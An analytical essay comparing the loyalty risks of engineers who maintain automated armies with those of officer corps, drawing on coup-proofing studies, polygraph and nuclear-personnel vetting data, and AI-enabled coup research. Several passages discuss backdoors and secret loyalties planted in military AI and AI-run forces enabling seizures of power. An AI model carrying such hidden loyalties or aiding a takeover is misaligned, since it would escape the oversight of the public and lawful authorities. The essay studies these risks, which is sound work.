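# Whether a Small Engineering Staff Is Easier to Keep Loyal than an Officer Corps

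## The question and the background it needs

An automated security force is a police or military unit whose machines act on software instructions, with few or no humans in the chain of command. No state yet has a whole army or police service like this, though armed forces are already buying the parts. A ruler with human soldiers depends on an officer corps, the commissioned leaders who pass orders to the ranks, while a ruler with machines would depend on maintainers, the people who build, update, test or run the software that the machines obey. Maintainers would probably be far fewer than officers, at least counting only those who can change how the machines behave. It is less clear whether they would be easier to keep loyal. A ruler can check a small group more thoroughly, but each member may hold more power and may have no replacement.

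### The people who can refuse

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that no dictator rules alone. A dictator needs police officers, intelligence analysts, censors and clerks, and any of them may shirk, steal, leak or conspire. The ones with weapons matter most because they can remove him. A coup is a seizure of power by soldiers or other elites who use or threaten force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some took only a few battalions, as long as the plotters kept the rest of the army from stepping in.

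*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains a government. First, the government cannot antagonise its police, intelligence services and army too far, or do too much harm to the part of the population their members come from, because these forces can overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Second, a whole organisation, or one person in it, can use discretion and decline an order.

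An army can let a ruler fall without staging a coup itself, by staying in barracks while a rival seizes the palace. This kind of disloyalty is easy to overlook. Maintainers could do something similar by letting a system fail at the right moment.

The value of soldiers' power to refuse orders is debatable. The great majority of the men in Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot civilians in occupied Poland when their officers told them to. As a general rule, then, it is too generous to hold, as the online text on automation and tyranny *liberty by design* does, that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even on a direct order. A ruler is probably restrained more by not knowing beforehand which units will obey. Sometimes one person is enough to prevent an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov talked a submarine captain, who wrongly believed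 that war had begun, out of launching a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with preventing a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for such disobedience.

Armed supporters also cost money. Roff, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in March 2016, started from a theory that leaders survive by supplying a "winning coalition" with goods and status. Autonomous weapons don't have to be given pay or rank. A leader who can repress people cheaply and reliably, including members of his own coalition, has less reason to buy their support. Roff concluded that authoritarian governments would have strong incentives to acquire such weapons for use at home.

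### What changes when machines replace them

Forethought argues in its report that advanced AI would let a head of state or a general replace human personnel with systems loyal to one person, and so stage a coup without persuading anybody. The AI described in the report outperforms top human experts and can run robots able to do everything a soldier does.

The report argues that law and public scrutiny would discourage making robot soldiers slavishly loyal, but that these pressures could fail. It does not assume such loyalty by default. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has respectable grounds to ask for machines that obey him. Designers will struggle to specify what a machine should do when an order conflicts with the law, or when two authorities disagree about what the law is. In a war scare, a government may decide that it cannot wait for the tests. In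 one scenario that combines these problems, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry, the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. This could matter even if the army were only partly automated, because some coups have taken only a few battalions.

Kulveit and colleagues reach much the same conclusion without assuming a plot. In their account, states automate because their rivals do, because machines are expected to cost less, and because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build up independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. As states automate, both of the old restraints weaken. The government no longer has to worry about the mood of its troops, and no soldier is in a position to refuse an order.

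Somebody has to control the automated force, and it will rarely be the ruler, because, as Gunitsky argues, the work is too technical for him to evaluate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a police and army of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty. It also warns that somebody else could take over such a force through political subversion, backdoors, cyberattack or instructions that insiders insert. Forethought likewise allows that a senior employee could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. Automation therefore removes the officer's power to refuse orders, but it gives the engineer opportunities to subvert the force that no officer had.

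*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the starting point. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because software can only simulate commitment or honour. It also predicts that attempts to align autonomous systems with a regime's values will fail as the technology develops in unpredictable ways, so AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The prediction of outright failure is sweeping, and a ruler needs his drones only to follow instructions, not to feel honour. But a weaker version, that the behaviour of these systems may drift, is plausible. If it does, somebody must keep testing and retraining them, and the ruler will always need engineers.

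### How far automation has gone

Automation has gone further in individual weapons than in armies as a whole. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this as one of the first documented cases of machines choosing targets without direct human control. It also describes a growing reliance on AI for tactical decisions and the US military's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft. Jamming is another reason to make drones autonomous, since a drone that needs no radio link to an operator keeps working when the enemy cuts the link. Even so, Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI systems were built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for whether the instructions were legal.

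Domestic repression still depends on people. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI has given autocrats extraordinary powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on henchmen for enforcement, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Office work may be automated before enforcement. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan in 2026 for autonomous AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years. That plan concerns clerks. Replacing officers with engineers is still hypothetical, so most of the evidence about how those engineers would behave has to come from people in comparable positions.

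### Who the maintainers are, and how many

"Maintainer" covers several jobs, and they differ a good deal in what the person doing them can reach.

| Job | Daily work | What the person can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and training | Write the control code, collect data, train the models | How every later version behaves |
| Testing and approval | Run trials, sign off each version | Whether a faulty or doctored version goes out |
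| Release | Send approved versions to machines in the field | The copy that the machines actually run |
| Networks and keys | Run communications, hold the cryptographic keys that prove an order or update genuine | Who can give the machines orders at all |
| Hardware repair | Fix, fuel, arm and replace machines | The machines in one workshop or depot |

Everyone here except the repair crews may have "deep access", meaning the ability to alter the behaviour of many machines from one desk. Some of these people may not be on the ruler's payroll. Gunitsky notes that most autocracies cannot build frontier AI and will have to rent it. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Emirates' flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi. A ruler who rents AI may have maintainers he has never met and has no power to investigate.

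A few hundred is a convenient figure for the size of the staff, but it is only an illustration, because no fully automated force exists whose payroll could confirm it. Existing guesses vary widely. Gunitsky speaks of a small staff of engineers and data scientists without giving a number. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay on drone warfare, expects the most effective nations to organise themselves around a "4-5 digit number" of exceptionally skilled AI engineers, or anywhere from a thousand to just under a hundred thousand. That number covers the talent behind a whole war effort, though, and most of those engineers would never touch a live weapons system.

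A much larger figure comes from an early forum debate. *Near-Term Risk*, a post prompted by a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, warned that drones able to kill without a human decision would let a small number of people concentrate a very large amount of power. Readers replied that the number might not be so small once logistics, maintenance and programming were included. One participant put it at roughly 270,000, assuming as many programmers as Microsoft had employees and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had. Another cited US Air Force figures that it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, against fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. The comparison understates the F-16's relative staffing needs because it stays up for only a few hours, but an aircraft without a pilot clearly still needs many people on the ground.

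These numbers are compatible because they count different people. The repair and supply workforce grows with the number of machines, while one software team can serve a thousand drones or a hundred thousand. If 300 people out of a workforce of 270,000 had deep access, that would be one in 900. "A few hundred" is a defensible estimate of how many people have deep access, but it is wrong as an estimate of the whole workforce.

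Even for deep access, the number of people depends on the ruler's choices. It is a few hundred only if he shuts everyone else out of the code, the release system and the keys. In a loosely run organisation, thousands might be able to push a change to the machines. The number could also fall well below a few hundred. Forethought expects that AI may eventually replace the human developers of AI, leaving only senior leaders in charge of the systems. Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced that AI would soon run itself, but doubts this will happen in the foreseeable future. If the researcher is right, the ruler will have to worry about the loyalty of the software, and about whoever shaped it last, instead of the loyalty of engineers.

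### The three claims

The optimistic claim is the oldest. Most of it appears in a reader's comment beneath Roff's post on Duck of Minerva. The commenter suggests that the remote operators of riot-control robots could be fewer than riot police, more closely supervised through digital records, and gathered in a few places where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. The premises below apply this argument to maintainers.

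1. The staff with deep access is small.
2. A ruler can therefore spend more time and money examining each person, both before granting access and afterwards.
3. Closer examination finds the disloyal.
4. The ruler removes the people he finds, so his risk falls.

Premise 2 is close to arithmetic. Premise 3 is empirical and doubtful, since repeating a method that cannot tell loyal people from disloyal ones does not improve it. The conclusion in 4 also depends on the unstated assumption that a disloyal person whom the ruler misses can do no more harm than a disloyal officer could. This assumption contradicts the second claim.

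1. The machines do not judge orders. They carry out whatever their software accepts as an order.
2. Maintainers can change what the software accepts, or stop it working.
3. One change reaches every machine that runs the software.
4. One maintainer who defects can therefore do what many officers would have had to agree to do together.

Engineers can design against each of the first three premises. Forethought wants military AI systems that refuse to take part in a coup, that no single person controls, and that are built with AI from several independent suppliers. It also explains why a government in a hurry might end up with the opposite. If AI from one leading project designs most of the weapons and reuses the same techniques and code, a few flaws could expose most of the force. How much power one maintainer has therefore depends partly on engineering and partly on how rushed the ruler was.

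A ruler could accept both claims and still not know whether he was safer, because having fewer possible traitors may not make up for the harm each could do. The third claim concerns people who need not be traitors, at least at first.

1. Some maintainers know things that nobody else knows, and the ruler cannot replace them quickly.
2. A person whom the ruler cannot replace can ask for something in return for continuing to work.
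3. Several such people, if they act together, can deny the ruler the use of his force.
4. People who can deny a ruler his force can dictate terms to him, and in the end decide who rules.

Because of this danger, *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) calls such engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard of the Roman emperors. Premise 2 describes something that happens in ordinary workplaces, such as when the only person who understands the payroll system gets a raise. Premise 3 assumes more, because people under surveillance have to find and trust each other before they can make a joint demand. Premise 4 assumes the most. Engineers who switch off a ruler's drones may bring him down, but to choose his successor they would have to agree on a candidate and then keep control of the machines while everyone else with a claim to power tried to take them.

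## What loyalty means, and how officers have been kept loyal

Comparing engineers with officers requires a definition of loyalty that fits both, and the most useful one is conduct under temptation. A loyal person goes on serving a ruler when betrayal would pay better and would probably succeed. In rough terms, someone who is in a position to betray a ruler does so when

pG − (1 − p)L > W + K

where p is the chance that the betrayal succeeds, G is what he gains if it does, L is what he loses if it fails, and W is what his present position is worth to him. K is his loyalty, meaning the extra gain he would turn down.

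Several things that rulers mistake for loyalty are covered by other terms in the formula. Fear is a large L or a small p, and the lack of a better offer is a small G. Both can change quickly if a rival arrives with money or the secret police begin to look weak. Liking the ruler may raise K, but it doesn't have to, since a clerk who is fond of the king may still sell the king's papers to pay off a debt.

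A ruler can't work out K from years of good service, because an officer who has never had an offer has the same record as one who has refused three. Asking people about their motives isn't much more reliable. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed coup-makers for around six hours each, and then people who knew them, but he says he still could not establish why they had acted (*Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Democracy Paradox podcast, 2022). Some told him convincingly that they had moved against an elected leader because he had become less democratic, but Singh then found out that they had been plotting, or at least toying with the idea, years earlier.

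### An order to fire on a crowd

An officer may be loyal to a person, to an office (whoever lawfully holds the presidency), or to a constitution, which sets out how someone comes to hold the office and what he may order. Usually, obeying an order satisfies all three loyalties. But suppose the president orders a colonel to fire on an unarmed crowd, which the law forbids. A colonel loyal to the president personally would fire, while one loyal to the constitution would refuse. It is less clear what loyalty to the office requires, because the order comes from the president but no president has the authority to give it.

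Something close to this happened in Moscow in August 1991. A group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home, and the vice-president declared himself acting president. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with a crowd around it. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book *Seizing Power*, recounts that the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin but called off their attack at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

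A soldier who refused to storm the parliament would have betrayed his own minister, but he would also have kept faith with the law and perhaps saved the lives of the people outside. A ruler has reason to fear that refusal will lead to something worse. Singh points out in the same interview that protesters often succeed partly because soldiers will not fire on them and are willing to push the leader out. He counts the risings in Tunisia, Egypt and the Philippines as both revolutions and coups. Successful coup-proofing therefore protects the ruler, but whatever makes an army more loyal to one man tends to leave the public less safe.

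An engineer who maintains the machines would face the same conflict as a soldier in front of a crowd, but perhaps months earlier, at a desk, when a superior asks him to remove a rule that stops the machines from firing at unarmed people. He may not know what the change is for, which probably makes him less likely to refuse. But he also has time to think and to consult a colleague, which the soldier rarely has.

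### The tools and their record

In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from their own armies. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still ruling when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

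Saddam and Asad both relied on what Quinlivan calls communities of trust, groups bound by family, tribe or religion. Such groups are often small. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, and the Alawites, Asad's religious minority, about 12 per cent of Syria's. Quinlivan calculates that of every 1,000 Syrians, 13.7 were Alawite men aged 20 to 39. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order in an internal conflict may take 20, as in Northern Ireland. The Alawites could therefore fill the posts from which someone might launch a coup, but they could not supply a large army by themselves. Saddam dealt with the shortage by using party files that recorded each member's tribe, putting trusted men in key positions and moving doubtful ones to marginal positions.

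Kinship and shared religion secure less loyalty than they appear to. Salah al-Jadid, whom Asad forced out in 1970, was also an Alawite general and had been Asad's partner in a coup four years earlier. Saddam married two daughters to important officials, but these sons-in-law later defected, and were murdered after they returned. Relatives and co-religionists are probably reliable because they expect to fall with the ruler. In the formula, this gives them a small G, at least when the challenger comes from outside the group.

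The second main method these regimes use is to maintain rival forces. Quinlivan describes a parallel army that reports to the ruler through its own chain of command and carries the same kind of weapons as the regular army. It only has to engage disloyal troops near the capital, not win a civil war. The Saudis put the regular army in distant bases along the invasion routes and stationed the National Guard between those bases and the capital. They recruited the Guard from tribes that had stood by the founder of the kingdom. They also restricted fuel for air force training flights, which limited how far a disloyal pilot could get. Overlapping security agencies watched the armed forces and one another.

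De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this practice, known as counterbalancing, with data on security forces in many countries over time and with sixteen case studies. She found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because rival forces give some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than because they stop plotters from coordinating. She also describes the drawbacks in her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, which according to the New Books Network draws on an original dataset of security forces in 100 countries. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she says that the regular army may resent its rivals enough to attempt new coups, and that an attempt is more likely to grow into a civil war.

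Rotation and political officers are both ways to control the commander himself. Rotation moves him to a new post before he and his troops become attached to each other, but it also removes him just as he learns the job. A political officer is a party representative who serves beside a commander and watches him. In the early Red Army, the commander's orders also needed the political officer's signature. Iraq's Baath Party went further after its 1968 coup by purging officers it suspected and making party members regular officers in their place.

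Higher pay raises W, and rulers use it freely, but its effect may depend on who receives it. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied officers' salaries and public spending in the Middle East and North Africa. They found that rival forces and a larger share of spending on defence do more to prevent coups by elite officers than by lower-ranking ones. That is plausible, since a big defence budget passes through generals' hands first and a captain may see little of it.

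Scholars disagree about how much these methods achieve. Quinlivan treats the survival of the three regimes as the essential proof that their methods worked. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the same region from 1950 to 2013, accepts that sophisticated coup-proofing ends strings of coups and gives a ruler more time. But it also finds that the underlying risk of a coup stays high, even for rulers who last for decades. The two findings are consistent if coup-proofing mostly changes p and W. In that case, K is no higher than before, and officers keep waiting for a better moment.

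### Why able subordinates are dangerous

A ruler could also choose people who would be bad at betraying him. Gunitsky quotes Hannah Arendt on regimes that preferred "crackpots and fools" because their mediocrity guaranteed their loyalty. This is the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which able subordinates tend to be more dangerous, so rulers prefer less able ones. The political scientist Gehlbach credits the first model of it to "Dictators and Their Viziers", a paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin.

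The argument is about information. A challenger may ask a vizier, or chief minister, for help against the ruler, and an able vizier is better at telling whether the challenger is strong enough to win. In an invented example, three challengers in ten are strong, and the vizier gets 10 from joining a winner, −20 from joining a loser, and 2 from staying with his ruler. A mediocre vizier who cannot tell the challengers apart expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 from switching sides, so he never switches. An able vizier joins the strong challengers and turns the weak ones away, so he betrays his ruler three times in ten. Neither vizier has any loyalty in the sense of K, and the mediocre one is safe to employ only because he can't tell which challengers would win.

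In the same example, doubling the able vizier's loss from 20 to 40 does not change his choices, because he betrays only when he expects to win. If half of the challengers are strong, he betrays half the time while the fool still stays loyal, so an insecure ruler has more reason to hire fools. Paying the able vizier more than 10 would keep him loyal until a challenger offered more. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the paper's two authors, calls this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work and is often impractical for precise forecasts.

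Other models add different reasons to be wary of talented subordinates. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. That choice depends partly on how well he expects to do without this dictator, and competent people can usually expect to do better. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the right-hand man can try to replace the ruler.

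Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia that may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran, was poorly trained and often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. The Republican Guard did better. It began as a small force in the capital, and Saddam filled it with party members and, increasingly, men from his home town. In October 1980, after hasty training in urban warfare, its one brigade and a special forces brigade took the city of Khorramshahr, where the first Iraqi troops had stalled. By 1986 the Guard had about seven brigades. So a ruler can have subordinates who are both reliable and capable if he needs few of them and picks them carefully. This is the best precedent in the military record for the optimistic claim about a small engineering staff, though a ruler can't turn loyal relatives into engineers with a short training course.

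### Joining the side that will win

In a coup, p depends largely on what the officers themselves believe, whereas so far it has been a fact about the challenger that a clever vizier can discover. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted from his book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who hears tanks at night asks mainly which side the other officers will join, rather than which side he prefers, and he knows that they are asking the same about him.

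Singh set this account against two older ones, which treat a coup either as a battle that the stronger side wins or as an election that the more popular side wins. He assembled a record of coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and closely studied seven attempts in Ghana and the Soviet attempt. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Some officers said they backed the side that seemed to be winning, even though they preferred the other, because they wanted to avoid bloodshed. This explains why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they will back the plotters and the coup will succeed.

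It also explains why meetings matter so much. In 1978 almost all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong, but meeting without him would have aroused suspicion. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings that ended in a bloodless coup.

Rank helps coup plotters because senior officers can call meetings, control information and make success look certain. Singh divides plotters into generals at the top, majors to colonels in the middle, and captains and below at the bottom. Orbach reports Singh's finding that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. Of the 471 coup attempts in Singh's data, 238 succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) gives figures for a similar division, based on 477 attempts between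 1950 and 2017.

| Who led the attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite officers, who already belonged to the political elite | 191 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers, who did not | 286 | 29% |

Albrecht and colleagues sort plotters by political position, which usually follows rank. They class the 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officers' coup, even though a general took part. They class Colonel Nasser's move against that general two years later as an elite coup, because Nasser by then sat in the ruling junta. The figures also do not give the odds that any particular general would face. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters strike at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects the risks that plotters will accept. No dataset counts the generals who judged their chances poor and did not attempt a coup.

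Singh's critics think he leaves too little room for loyalty in the sense of K. One counterexample, from Orbach, is the July 1944 plot against Hitler. The conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them, and some believed it for an afternoon. But both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow their generals while Hitler was alive, and once it was clear he had survived, the conspirators' supporters began to desert. In Japan in 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and might have won over the undecided if the emperor had not ordered the army to put them down. Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar objection in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the messages other officers received, but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested them.

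These cases limit Singh's theory more than they refute it. Devotion to Hitler or the emperor mattered partly because every officer knew that the others felt it, or had to act as though they did. The loyal officers in Ghana are harder to reconcile with the theory. Even if most of a ruler's officers are loyal, their loyalty may protect him very little once they expect him to lose.

### The same tools tried on engineers

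Of the methods used to keep officers loyal, pay carries over best to engineers. Giving 300 engineers an extra $1 million a year each costs $300 million, the same as giving 30,000 officers an extra $10,000 each. Rulers have paid more than that for protection. Gunitsky reports that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince gave a security company half a billion dollars to build a battalion of foreign soldiers for use against internal revolts. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by offering deferments from conscription, subsidising their mortgages and exempting their firms from tax. Such benefits raise W, which is enough to stop a man from emigrating but may not stop him from accepting a large bribe. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to offer such a bribe if it could disable an army through one person.

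A ruler can also hire foreign engineers, as earlier rulers hired foreign guards. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest coup-proofing device and cites the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard. A foreigner has no local faction behind him and no relatives among the protesters. Software skills transfer easily between countries, so a ruler could recruit engineers abroad more easily than most armies can. But a foreign engineer can return home, and his own government may take an interest in his work.

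Rival engineering teams are the obvious counterpart of rival forces. De Bruin's result suggests that splitting engineers into two teams helps a ruler only if the second team stands to lose from a successful betrayal by the first and is able to resist it. For engineers, resisting means noticing and undoing what the other team has done.

Appointing kin works much less well for engineers than for officers, as arithmetic like Quinlivan's shows. Suppose the ruler needs 300 engineers and his tribe is 0.1 per cent of the population, as Saddam's was. If skill is spread evenly, the country must have 300,000 qualified engineers for the tribe to have 300, and all 300 would have to take the job. For a group as large as the Alawites, the country would need only 2,500. Favoured families often get better schooling, which would lower these numbers, and a ruler can send his nephews to study, though that takes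 years. He might do better to give relatives the posts that need trust more than rare skill, such as holding the cryptographic keys or approving releases, but a relative who cannot read the code he approves depends on whoever explains it to him.

Rotation also works less well on engineers. It keeps officers loyal by separating commanders from men who might follow them, but engineers have no troops. They build up knowledge of the system in a post, and the ruler loses some of that knowledge by moving them. Choosing mediocre people works even less well. A mediocre general can hold a quiet province for years, but an engineer without much skill may release an update that grounds the drones.

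The trade-off between loyalty and competence applies to engineers in an altered form. An able vizier is dangerous because he can judge who will win, but an engineer can be very good at control software and bad at palace politics. By Egorov and Sonin's reasoning, such an engineer is no more dangerous than an incompetent vizier, unless he runs the surveillance systems that show how secure the regime is. The concern about prospects elsewhere applies fully to engineers, because the next government will need people to run the machines, whereas a general who has ordered massacres can expect little from it.

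Some of the old protections against disloyal officers have no counterpart for engineers. A political officer did not have to be a soldier to see that a commander was turning his guns towards the palace. But only another engineer could understand an engineer's code, and the ruler would have to secure that engineer's loyalty too. Garrisons between the army and the capital, like those in Saudi Arabia, would not help either, because software updates can reach the machines without passing through a garrison.

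Officers' uncertainty about one another also protects a ruler, and engineers may have less of it. Ghana's commanders needed a pretext to meet, but engineers who maintain the same system have to meet, probably daily, and the ruler can't forbid it without stopping the work. On the other hand, engineers are political outsiders, like the combat officers whose coups usually fail. They also lack a precedent. Singh finds that coups are more common where earlier ones have succeeded, because officers then expect others to join. No group of engineers has yet taken a country this way, so the first to try would have little reason to expect support, though its success would give later groups more.

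Officers also hold back because they do not want their own men to die. Singh's interviews suggest that this is why coups usually cause few deaths, since commanders who think they are losing tend to give up before the shooting spreads. An engineer who has taken control of half the machines has no soldiers to lose, and so has less reason to stop.

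## Whether a few hundred people are easier to vet

The optimistic claim assumes that closer vetting finds disloyal people. Vetting means judging a person's reliability before granting access and again at intervals. How well it identifies disloyal people depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of people in the group who are disloyal before testing. The detection rate is the share of disloyal people who fail the test, and the false-alarm rate is the share of loyal people who fail it.

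### Eight spies and 1,598 innocent people

The best-known illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a US scientific advisory body. A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and US agencies use it to look for spies among their staff. The council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If the examiners require stronger signs of deception, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The chair of the council's committee said neither result was acceptable when he presented its findings (Fienberg, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, 2002).

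Loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so a test that wrongly fails even a modest share of them will fail far more loyal employees than spies. A test that catches 8 of the 10 spies could fail only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees if spies are to make up half of those who fail.

Real polygraph screening probably does worse than the council's example, which assumed a higher accuracy than the research supports. The 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which the examiner can ask about one known act. A security screener has to ask the much vaguer question of whether someone has ever passed on a secret. Fienberg's committee found no studies of the test on alleged spies, and a real spy may have trained to beat it.

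### The same test on officers and maintainers

Suppose a ruler tests 5,000 officers and 300 maintainers, and one person in a thousand in each group is disloyal. The test detects 80 per cent of disloyal people and wrongly fails 16 per cent of loyal ones.

| | 5,000 officers | 300 maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal people | 5 | 0.3 |
| Disloyal people who fail the test | 4 | 0.24 |
| Disloyal people who pass | 1 | 0.06 |
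| Loyal people who fail | 799 | 48 |
| Disloyal share of those who fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The fractions are averages over many imaginary staffs. About three staffs of 300 in every four would have no disloyal member at all.

The test is no more accurate for the small group than for the large one. The small group contains fewer disloyal people, but the ruler has that advantage without testing anybody. If he tests his maintainers, he will usually investigate 48 people, find nothing, and not know whether his staff is loyal or his investigators missed someone.

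The base rate of disloyalty may also differ between the groups. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to recruit a maintainer than a captain in a provincial garrison. If one maintainer in a hundred were disloyal, the staff would have three disloyal members on average, and the test would miss 0.6 of them instead of 0.06. A larger share of the alarms would be true, about 5 per cent, but the ruler would be in more danger.

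A small staff does make it cheaper to follow up the alarms, because investigating 48 people thoroughly costs much less than investigating 799. This matters most to a small or poor state, since a large one could investigate either number. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) reports that the main US vetting agency carried out about 142,800 investigations for Top Secret clearances in the 2025 financial year. For a government of that size, having few maintainers helps mainly with work that takes months of an expert's time, such as tracing a person's money through several countries.

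Thorough investigations make mistakes too. Suppose the investigators identify 80 per cent of the disloyal people who reach them and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the loyal. They would condemn two or three of the 48 loyal maintainers and, on average, 0.19 disloyal ones, so more than nine in ten of the people they condemned would be innocent. The two stages together would catch only 64 per cent of disloyal people, because a traitor who passes either stage escapes. The council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. But it noted that no accurate follow-up test existed, and it found no serious research on how well a series of different checks would work.

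A frightened ruler might skip the investigations and dismiss all 48. He would lose 16 per cent of his engineers and remove, on average, 0.25 traitors. He would also lose 16 per cent of his officer corps if he dismissed every officer who failed, but he could promote captains to fill the gaps. If he repeated the test every year and each year's errors were independent of the last, half of the loyal maintainers would have failed at least once after four years. In practice, the same nervous people would probably fail repeatedly. The council also warned that skilled staff may leave for fear of a false result.

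### Vetting the people who handle nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department has intensively vetted everyone with access to nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the programme. A candidate must pass a security investigation, a check of his medical and psychological history and an interview with a certifying official. Supervisors keep assessing him while he holds the post. In 1990 the programme covered about 66,500 people, far more than a few hundred, but the military examined them much more closely than it does ordinary soldiers.

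It also removed many of them. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the Defense Department's annual figures. In 1975 commanders permanently removed 5,128 of 119,625 people, or 4.3 per cent. The rate peaked at 5.0 per cent in 1978, fell to 2.6 per cent in 1986 and was 2.9 per cent in 1990. Removals over the sixteen years totalled 66,133.

| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People |
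|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989) | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Disloyalty is not on the list, although GAO says the programme assesses loyalty along with integrity and discretion. A few disloyal people may have been removed under another heading, such as contempt for authority. Mostly, though, the programme identified people who were unfit for the work, which is easier than identifying disloyal ones. At the same rates, a ruler with 300 maintainers would lose between 8 and 15 of them a year. He might think that worthwhile, since an engineer who drinks can accidentally release a faulty update, but he would learn little about treason.

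The military's record on drugs suggests that vetting works when a cheap test can detect the problem. Abrams attributes the fall in removals mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Marijuana and amphetamines leave traces in urine, so a cheap test finds them even in people who deny using them. No such test existed for LSD. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, reports that while drug use in the forces fell, the use of hallucinogens may have risen, perhaps because of the campaign itself. Disloyalty leaves no trace in the body for a test to find, and disloyal engineers could likewise avoid whatever the vetters look for.

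Some of the programme's failures became public because people died. Abrams describes several cases from 1989 and 1990 connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification. One certified technician, a member of the crew responsible for firing a submarine's 24 nuclear missiles, murdered an elderly couple. Another shot three people dead and then killed himself. Recent reviews had found nothing that might have disqualified them. GAO reports that in the second case the man's peers knew he drank heavily and carried an unauthorised handgun, but the information never reached the programme's supervisors.

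Such cases don't yield a detection rate, because nobody knows how many unreliable people never caused a scandal. The 1,900 removals in 1990 include only the people whom commanders noticed over a whole year, for reasons that ranged from psychiatric illness to a bad attitude. They therefore don't establish Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces contained at least that many unstable people at any one time.

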